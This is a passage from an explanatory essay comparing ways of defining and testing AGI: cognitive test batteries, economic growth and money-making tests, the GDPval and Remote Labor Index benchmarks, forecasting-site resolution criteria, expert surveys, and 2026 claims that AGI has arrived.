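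The best reply to the objection builds on that difference. An IQ test estimates a hidden trait from a small sample of tasks, so it relies heavily on correlations among human test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues test a long list of abilities one by one and mostly use CHC theory as a checklist. A model that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a memory problem, regardless of how other models' scores correlate. On this view, the battery doesn't need a machine version of g, because it never infers one ability from another.

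This reply works better for failures than for passes. GPT-5's 57% is good evidence that it fell short of the standard, since it failed many tasks that people find simple, even if some failures had more to do with slow servers or the rules on tools. A future 100% would be harder to interpret. Reynolds argues that passing tests in many fields could mean that a system is generally capable, but could also mean something narrower, such as that it does well on short tasks that resemble its training data. Testing more fields doesn't show which explanation is right. Testers would have to change the conditions that the narrower explanations rely on, by setting longer tasks or using unfamiliar formats. The paper recommends a modest version of this, in which testers reword questions or substitute similar ones to catch models that have memorised the answers.

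### Economic value and physical skill

Even a perfectly valid score wouldn't show how much work a system could take over. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economic value and say that their score does not directly predict automation. They reject the reported $100 billion profit test because, they argue, a narrow technology can make a great deal of money, as the iPhone has. They also exclude physical skills, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. Their closest test to a physical skill is moving a mouse pointer, which a system can do with a virtual mouse.

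"A Definition of AGI" uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. A system could therefore meet the paper's definition of AGI without meeting the standard in OpenAI's charter. With full marks for general knowledge, it would know as much science and history as a very good student, but it might know too little tax law to replace an accountant. Conversely, a system that could neither hear nor speak might do most of the work in an accounting firm, but it could not score more than 90% under the paper's definition.

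## Definitions by economic effect

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left economic value out of their score. Others would judge AI almost entirely by its economic effects, such as changes in growth, jobs or a bank balance, and would ignore how a system does on tests of memory or reasoning. Satya Nadella, Mustafa Suleyman and Holden Karnofsky each proposed a well-known test of this kind, though none of them presented it as a definition of AGI.

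### Growth, a million dollars and a new industrial revolution

In a February 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Satya Nadella*), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed AI companies' claims to have reached some AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He argued that if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, economic growth should be similar to that period's, and that the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%".

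Nadella didn't say whether the 10% was after inflation or how many years it had to last. In the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world. In current dollars, world output rose by more than 10% in 2021, because economies were recovering from the pandemic and prices were rising. After inflation, the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, so it takes about 23 years to double, compared with a little over seven years at 10%.

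Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform "in a few months". The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could still approve some steps, open a bank account and sign the papers. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and expected such systems to arrive well before AGI.

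"Make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. If the AI sells 25,000 gadgets at $40 each, it takes in $1 million, but if each gadget costs $36 to make and deliver, it keeps only $100,000. The result also depends on competition. A system might pass if it opened the first shop of its kind, but make nothing if 10,000 copies of it opened the same shop at the same time.

A later version is even looser. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes Suleyman asking whether an agent can "legally turn" $100,000 into $1 million. The quoted words include no deadline or retail platform, so an investment fund that returned 8% a year would pass in 30 years, and a program that put the whole $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass one time in ten. The 2023 wording excludes both, but a single success under it could still be luck.

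Hackaday, a technology site, objected that most people aren't intelligent by this measure either. That is true, but Suleyman wanted to know what an AI could get done, and had said that he wasn't testing intelligence as such.

Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns consequences, a collection of narrow programs could qualify. His alternative definition, which is easier to check, covers systems that could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, without human help and at a similar cost. It measures capability and uses a fixed list of jobs.

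How much growth would be "comparable" is unclear. Britain's economy grew by less than 3% a year during most of the Industrial Revolution, which is slower than the world economy grows now. But growth became much faster than before and stayed that way. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, therefore took transformative AI to mean AI that would speed up growth about tenfold again, to 20% or 30% a year, well above Nadella's 10%.

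| Test | Threshold | What it measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | World growth of 10% a year | Output of the whole economy | Nobody named; in practice, statistical agencies |
| Suleyman | $1 million from $100,000 in a few months | Money that one system makes | Nobody named |
| Karnofsky | A transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect on society | Nobody named; in practice, historians |

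### What growth figures can and can't show

A growth test is appealing because statistical agencies already publish the figures and have no stake in whether AGI has arrived. An AI company can choose which test scores to publish and can train a model to do well on those tests, but it can't train a model on future figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Growth also reflects things that test scores leave out, such as whether a system is reliable and cheap enough to use.

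National GDP figures can still mislead. Ireland reported in 2016 that its GDP had grown by 26% the year before. Most of that growth came from multinational companies moving assets onto their Irish books. World growth is harder to inflate this way, because such moves mostly shift recorded output from one country to another.

A more serious problem is that a technology's economic effects take time to appear. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calls growth and adoption figures lagging indicators, because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Nadella himself told Patel that the real difficulty in deploying AI is changing how companies work.

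Slow adoption can make a system fail Nadella's test, not just pass it later. Suppose a new system could double the world's output once everyone had adopted it, and the economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year. If adoption takes 8 years at a steady pace, growth rises to about 12% and the system passes. If adoption takes 20 years, growth rises only to about 6.6% and the system never passes.

Growth figures also don't show what caused the growth. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978 without AGI. Spending on AI can also raise growth before AI does any useful work. If a country with a GDP of $10 trillion increases its annual spending on building data centres by $200 billion, and imports none of the equipment, the increase alone adds two percentage points to growth. Nadella seems to have had this in mind when he said that growth "can't just be supply-side".

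AI can also do useful work without raising GDP. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the company's finance team used AI to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks faster than the year before. If the team's pay stays the same and OpenAI sells nothing extra, the time saved adds nothing to GDP.

### More lessons, a smaller share of GDP

Falling prices can shrink automated work's share of the economy, as the discussion of OpenAI's charter showed, and they also make growth hard to measure. Suppose an economy consists of private tutoring and everything else. An AI tutor arrives, the price of a lesson falls by nine-tenths, and families buy five times as many lessons. (The example ignores whatever the human tutors do next.)

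| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 100 | 500 |
| Price of a lesson | $10 | $1 |
| Spending on tutoring | $1,000 | $500 |
| Spending on everything else | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| GDP | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| Tutoring's share of GDP | 10% | 5.3% |

Tutoring has grown fivefold, but its share of GDP has almost halved. GDP growth depends on which prices statisticians use. In current prices, GDP has fallen by 5%. At the old price of $10 a lesson, it has risen by 40%, from $10,000 to $14,000. At the new price of $1, it has risen by 4.4%, from $9,100 to $9,500. American statisticians take a geometric average of the last two results, which gives about 21%. The economy therefore passes a 10% growth test by only two of these four methods. If the lessons became free, tutoring would disappear from GDP, however much children learned from it.

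Statisticians also revise growth figures, so 10.1% in March could become 9.7% by the following autumn. The United States publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP within about three months and revises them again in later years. The global growth figure also depends on how one converts currencies. Using purchasing power instead of market exchange rates usually adds about half a percentage point, because it gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. People could settle a bet on Nadella's test if they first agreed on a publication, a date, a price basis and a way of converting currencies.

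### Two tests that stand in for the economy

One way around the delay is to test whether an AI can do work that people pay for. OpenAI built GDPval for this purpose. A few weeks later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Both benchmarks measure capability, although their names are economic.

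To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer, such as accountants and lawyers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment firm has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

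Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, probably a little over a quarter of all US wages. Even a perfect score would therefore fall short of "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter.

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural plans and music arrangements. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed physical work or conversations with the client, and their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

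| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Average time a professional needs | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Better than the professional's work, or a tie | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client |
| Best result at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

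OpenAI's launch results have some credibility because a competitor's model came first. But the 47.6% score counts ties as well as wins, so it is further from equality with the experts than it looks. If a model and the experts were equally good and a fifth of comparisons ended in a tie, the model would score 60%, from 40% wins and 20% ties. The judgements are also noisy, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

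GPT-5.5's 84.9%, from April 2026, appears to be the last official GDPval score that compares a new OpenAI model with human experts. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead listed results from GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) that rates models using Elo, the chess rating system. In the original GDPval-AA, an AI judge compared models' work with other models' work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that those ratings therefore couldn't show how any model compared with people.

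The newer ratings still show rapid progress. GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494, and the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Opus 5 at 1,861. On the usual Elo scale, a judge would prefer Opus 5's work to GPT-5.5's about 89% of the time. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its successor to GPT-5.6, include no GDPval result of either kind.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, or from about 6 projects to about 38. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, reports the higher score, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Better test conditions probably account for some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, a model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI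 to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% and 6%

Project length can't explain much of the gap, at least within the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the longer ones. Brand and Burnham had given the longer working times as one reason for the low scores on the index. Length could matter because longer projects leave more room for mistakes. If a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete only about 35% of projects without a mistake.

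The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as documents or spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, and models have been weaker at images, video and 3D design than at text. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed.

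That project also shows why the choice of judge matters. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. An AI that can't use design software well enough to do the job is unlikely to catch another AI's mistakes in the same software.

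Neither result is wrong, because the tests sample different work. If all work resembled one test or the other, and the scores could be averaged according to each kind's share of the work, GPT-5.5 would match professionals at most work as long as at least 56% of it resembled GDPval. Nobody knows the real shares, and much work resembles neither test.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that tasks should not be chosen by share of GDP, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their own test therefore concentrates on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for tracking where advanced AI is most valuable, but it would be a poor way to test a definition of AGI that refers to most work, because it leaves out most workers.

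GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The AI gets complete instructions and all the necessary files, works alone and hands in the result once. Employees have to find out what their manager wants, ask colleagues for missing information and remember what went wrong last time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on both tests would mean workers spent more time delegating and checking, and would not show that AI could replace them.

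Epoch AI, the research organisation where Burnham works, has since tried to test models on something closer to a real job by giving them its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be unusable, so the models could not necessarily do 65% of the work. Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

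### What the economic definitions imply in late 2026

Nadella's test is clearly not met, because the world economy isn't growing at anything like 10% a year after inflation. Hong and colleagues observed in October 2026 that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of tests on which it beats people. They attribute this partly to the tests, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. The gap could also come from the usual delay before a new technology spreads, and growth figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

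Changes in employment are harder to interpret than changes in output. If companies hire fewer office workers, the cause could be AI, high interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier. A company can also automate much of its work without dismissing anyone. But these ambiguities don't make it hard to apply a definition that requires AI to have taken over most work, because people clearly still do most of it.

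Aguilera Briones argues that economic definitions cannot settle whether AGI exists without evidence that AI is replacing labour. This is too cautious for Nadella's test, which needs only a growth figure, but it fits Karnofsky's definition better, which is based on a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution. No such transition is visible yet, though people living through the start of one might not recognise it. AI does not meet Karnofsky's alternative definition based on most full-time jobs, because so many jobs in 2016 were on farms, on building sites and in shops. It is closer to meeting the one based on half of world wages, because computer work pays better, but neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers enough of the world's work to show whether it does.

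Suleyman thought in 2023 that an AI might pass his test in as little as two years. In January 2026 he still described it as the next milestone to watch for, and there seems to be no documented attempt under the full 2023 terms. The lack of one is only weak evidence that today's systems would fail, because Suleyman also wanted a public discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone put such a system to work.

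## Forecasting questions with written criteria

Neither Nadella nor Suleyman named anyone to decide whether an AI had passed his test. Forecasting websites have to settle their questions to score users' predictions, so the questions come with resolution criteria, the written conditions for answering yes or no or for fixing a date. Metaculus, one such site, has had two questions about general AI open since 2020. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on one and about 1,900 on the other.

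### Four tests for each question

Anthony (2020) asked in January when a single system would pass four tests (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*). A question about "general AI" followed in August, with four harder tests.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
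| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

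In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judge tries hard to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Dan Hendrycks, who later led the definition built on human cognitive testing, helped create both MMLU and APPS.

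The two questions use different comparison groups. A typical college-educated person should find the weaker question's tests easy, while "at least some humans" should be able to complete the tests in the general AI question. The latter requires a score of 90% across all of MMLU, which hardly anyone could achieve, as well as the ability to build a model car, so it seems to describe the combined abilities of several experts.

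A system has to pass all four tests, so a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another. This makes the verdict clear, but one flawed test can fail a system that should pass. If more than a quarter of the official answers in a single MMLU subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would fail.

Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, has a copy of the general AI question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to that copy, the question can resolve in three ways: someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses votes on it. A statement or a vote would make it unnecessary to run the tests, but the result would again depend on someone's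 judgment. Someone would have to decide whether a company with a product to sell was credible, and the author could win a committee vote with the support of just one of the experts he chose.

### A test that nobody runs

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes finals with four judges and four rounds, in each of which a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver. Mitsuku, which won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, fell far short of that. The 2019 contest used a format without judges, and then the prize ended.

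Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the last contest and had five forecasters, whose median answer was July 2031. It resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and closed with a community forecast of 60%. It was still unresolved in December 2024.

The weakly general AI question can still be resolved even though the prize has ended, because it requires only a test of the same type. But someone has to decide which other tests are similar enough.

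The silver standard was also noisy. Suppose a bot imitates people perfectly, so that each of the four judges can only guess. It would fool at least two of them in 11 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, or 69% of the time. A much worse bot, with a 30% chance of fooling each judge, would do so about 35% of the time. Metaculus's criterion includes the word "reliably", but even the perfect imitator would win three contests in a row only about a third of the time.

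A machine can also fail a Turing test by answering too well. Steve Worswick, Mitsuku's creator, said that a bot that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't sound very human. To pass, a system has to withhold some correct answers and claim to be human, and AI companies have little reason to train a model to do either. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a long and demanding Turing test, complain that nobody has planned such a test and that no company would build a model to pass it. One sold his shares for this reason. Another expects a test in 2029, because the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet that depends on one.

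These difficulties matter more because the Turing test is a major part of the questions. "On the Loebner Silver Prize", written when GPT-4 was new, called it the hardest of the four criteria for weak AGI because it is the only one in which an opponent looks for the system's weak points.

### Has AI passed three of the four?

By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, thought AI had passed everything on the weaker list except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

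The Turing test claim is open to dispute. It probably rests on an experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which the Manifold traders also discuss. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the judges don't seem to have been very good, since random guessing would have picked the model only half the time. Loebner judges had 25 minutes per round and were more practised. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a wider disagreement about language models, in which some people believe they have passed the Turing test and are intelligent, some that they have passed without being intelligent, and others that they haven't passed.

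The SAT criterion sounds much easier, but it requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. In 2020 this was a sensible way to keep developers from drilling a program on past papers. Modern language models, however, learn from a large part of the internet, which surely contains more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Read literally, the criterion might exclude every current model, even though nobody doubts that these models can do school mathematics.

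Mollick's three passes also came from three different models, but the question requires a single unified system. This matters little for the written tests, because newer models can presumably do whatever GPT-3 could, but it matters more for the game. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI had met the question's criteria in spirit by 2020, when GPT-3 could write about almost anything and DeepMind's Agent57 could play Atari games. But neither system could do both, and the rule exists to exclude such pairings, much as the singular "system" in OpenAI's 2019 contract excluded a collection of narrow programs.

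The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 adventure game in which the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. That makes it hard for programs that learn from their score. A language model that has read a walkthrough could follow it instead, but it isn't obvious that this would count as "learning" the game.

Even a simpler claim about Atari games took some work to settle. Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 Atari games that researchers usually use. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) thought this was probably enough to resolve a 2016 survey item about when AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. She first had to ask whether the baseline was as good as a professional tester, whether Agent57 had no game-specific knowledge, and whether the 57 games counted as "all Atari games".

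Her survey item had one advantage over the Metaculus questions. It asked when the feat would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it wanted to. The answer therefore doesn't have to wait for someone to run a test, but somebody has to judge what a lab could have done.

Both Metaculus questions were still open in late October 2026, and neither seems to have resolved since.

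### A date that stayed two years away

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community median, the date by which they collectively see a 50% chance of the event. The medians for both questions fell sharply in the early 2020s. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median for general AI went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. According to The Decoder, the median for weakly general AI was once as early as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in 2020. That question had not resolved by the end of January 2026.

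The movements since late 2024 are stranger.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Time away | General AI | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months | – | – |
| February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | 5 years |
| Mid-2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months | 2033 | 8 years |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | 7½ years |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | 6½ years |
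| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | 8 November 2030 | 4 years |

In December 2024, Metaculus users forecast that weakly general AI was two years away. Eighteen months later, the median forecast displayed on Metaculus was still two years away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone except company leaders expected. If the median had tracked only what AI can do, it should have fallen below two years.

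One explanation is that forecasters were waiting for someone to run the tests. Suppose they saw a 29% chance each year that somebody would have a qualifying system and demonstrate it. The chance that nobody would do so within two years would be 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the median would be two years away. If a year passed without a demonstration and they kept the same estimate, the median would still be two years away.

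80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how the mood also changed, with people expecting AGI much sooner in early 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and then later again. This fits the general AI question, whose median went from 2030 to 2033 within a few months. The people forecasting also changed over time, so the median can move without anyone revising a forecast.

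The drop between June and October 2026 is easier to connect with improvements in AI capability. Metaculus doesn't appear to have changed the criteria in those months, but one median moved about ten months earlier and the other more than two years earlier. New models came out in that period, including GPT-6 Astra, which did well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. That result is at least relevant to whether a language model could learn an old Atari game.

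In the October forecast, taken from a copy of the page dated 26 October, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability on weakly general AI arriving before 23 September, even though that date had passed. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts. Others may have thought that a qualifying system already existed and that the question would later resolve to a past date. The general AI question allows for this because it resolves to the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judging comes later.

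The Turing test is probably not the main obstacle in the general AI question. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the general AI median at the time. Only 175 people had answered, so the comparison is rough. The best models could probably already pass MMLU and APPS, which leaves assembling the toy Ferrari. Much of the general AI forecast may therefore have reflected expectations about robots' dexterity rather than about intelligence.

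A market's headline date can depend heavily on how it is calculated. In Manifold's Turing test market, the expected year was 2038 in March 2026, and Manifold displayed it as 2046 in May. This figure is an average rather than a median, and the last option, 2049, also covers every later year. Moving 40 percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 would raise the average by eight years. Traders may have decided that nobody would ever hold the test, which seems a more likely explanation for the change than anything AI did that spring.

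Readers who see only the titles of these questions are likely to take the dates as forecasts of AGI. An old web address for the weaker question contains the phrase "artificial general intelligence system", which suggests that "weakly" was added later. People also disagree about whether the criteria are too strict or too weak. The software researcher Andy Matuschak writes in his notes that the general AI criteria look more like weak superintelligence. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, traders put a 76% chance on the system that meets the criteria not deserving to be called AGI.

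### A series of markets loses its creator

On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and the person who writes it normally decides how it resolves. A user called RemNi created a series asking whether we would get AGI before 2025, before 2026, and so on up to 2048. The description defined AGI as a system that could in theory do any intellectual task a human can, and that could learn quickly and from experience. In a comment on *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi admitted to not having found clear criteria yet and planned to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. There is no such consensus, so traders were in effect betting on how RemNi would resolve the questions.

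Then RemNi deleted the account, and the moderators of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a market with 341 traders, had to choose a definition after people had already bet. The discussion under the market narrowed to two candidates. One was the long Turing test from "AGI When?". The other was the "drop-in remote worker", the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of an AI that a company could use in place of an employee who works from home.

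The moderator who led the discussion, dreev, disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO. He expected the remote worker standard to be harder to meet, which would favour his bets, so he leaned towards the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias. Many traders didn't want the Turing test. One had bet in the market because he thought it would not depend on one. Another objected that both candidates were weaker than RemNi's description, because a coding agent might replace a programmer without being able to learn from experience. Cancelling the markets would have avoided the choice but also taken back profits that people had already made.

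On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, tied the series to a different Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If that market shows no AGI by the end of a given year, the matching market in RemNi's series resolves NO. If it shows AGI by then, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" rather than automatically resolve the matching market YES.

The moderators chose dreev's market as the baseline, though dreev also bets in it. He has promised to explain his reasoning and, if necessary, to let someone else make the final decision. His description settles a few points that RemNi's left vague. Physical skills don't matter, an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, and a company's own claim to have built AGI isn't enough. But he also calls the definition "a work in progress" and tells people, in capital letters, not to trade yet.

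None of this mattered much for 2025, because at the start of November traders gave AGI before 2026 a chance of only 1.1%. Under the moderators' rule, the market should have resolved NO in January. It can't have resolved YES, because AGI before 2026 would also count for the market on AGI before 2027, which was still trading at 3% in May. The definition would be seriously tested only in a year when traders were evenly divided.

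The change of judge may have affected prices long before that. When someone asked why the chance of AGI before 2027 had fallen during 2025, one trader suggested that people had noticed the creator was gone and expected the moderators to be more conservative. Another blamed fading excitement about o3. If the first trader was right, part of the fall reflected the change of judge rather than traders' views about AI.

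By 2026 some of the traders were AI systems. One account, which says it belongs to three instances of Claude Opus 4.6, argues in a comment on the 2027 market that they are not AGI because they lose their working memory whenever it fills up and have to reconstruct it from notes. RemNi is no longer there to answer questions such as whether these notes count as learning from experience.

A newer market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition &gt;95%)?*, is meant to avoid all this by specifying who can grade a model. It accepts a score from the definition's authors, or from a third party whose grading is credibly comparable with theirs, if the score comes within six months of the model's release. But the deadline makes the old problem worse, because a model that nobody grades in that time can never count, however capable it is. The definition's authors don't seem to have published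 a score since GPT-5's.

A question about whether a company will announce AGI is much easier to resolve than one about whether AGI exists, but it measures only what companies say. Metaculus asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and the question resolved No.

### Every task or every occupation

Expert surveys don't have to resolve, but their results depend just as much on wording. Grace's group has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (early 2026) still treats this as the most recent large survey. The researchers answered before models that reason at length had appeared, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap between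 them still shows how much the wording affects the answers.

High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means that they could do the same for every occupation. "Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting" explains the gap between the two forecasts by claiming that full automation also requires deployment. But the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

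On that reading, the two dates should be close together. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as taking blood, keeping records and calming frightened patients, so machines that were better and cheaper at every task would also be better and cheaper at nursing. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction, or may have found it easier to imagine a machine doing one more task than to imagine the last occupation being automated. Either way, anyone who reports that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 could have reported a date two generations later from the same survey.

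The answers were also unstable over time. In one year, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) describes a newer survey with a more precise definition, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters estimated when an AI would outperform the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work while costing no more than five times as much as a person. Their median forecast was 2050, 17 years later than Metaculus's median for general AI the following month, even though Metaculus requires robotics and the panel's definition excludes physical work.

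The requirement to beat top specialists in nearly every field explains some of that difference, and the choice of forecasters may explain more. This panel includes superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress the most.

Lee compares the panel with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose 2026 edition makes nine predictions for the following year. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich is unusually careful about scoring his own predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so to score it he will have to choose a definition after seeing what the year's models can do.

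## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

Benaich expects AGI in 2027, but several prominent people said in 2026 that it had already arrived. Four academics argued this in the journal *Nature* in February. In September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought the company had reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither the academics nor Brockman set a threshold that others could check.

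### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", starts from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can handle "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can, but doesn't adopt it as a strict definition. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader quotes them as working out the concept from cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles".

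Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, but that there is no "bright line" between the two and any exact threshold would be arbitrary. This works well for people and calculators, but a threshold would have been most useful for language models, whose status is disputed.

They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each one, rather than setting a threshold. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. They therefore compare AI with an individual person, who can't do everything either.

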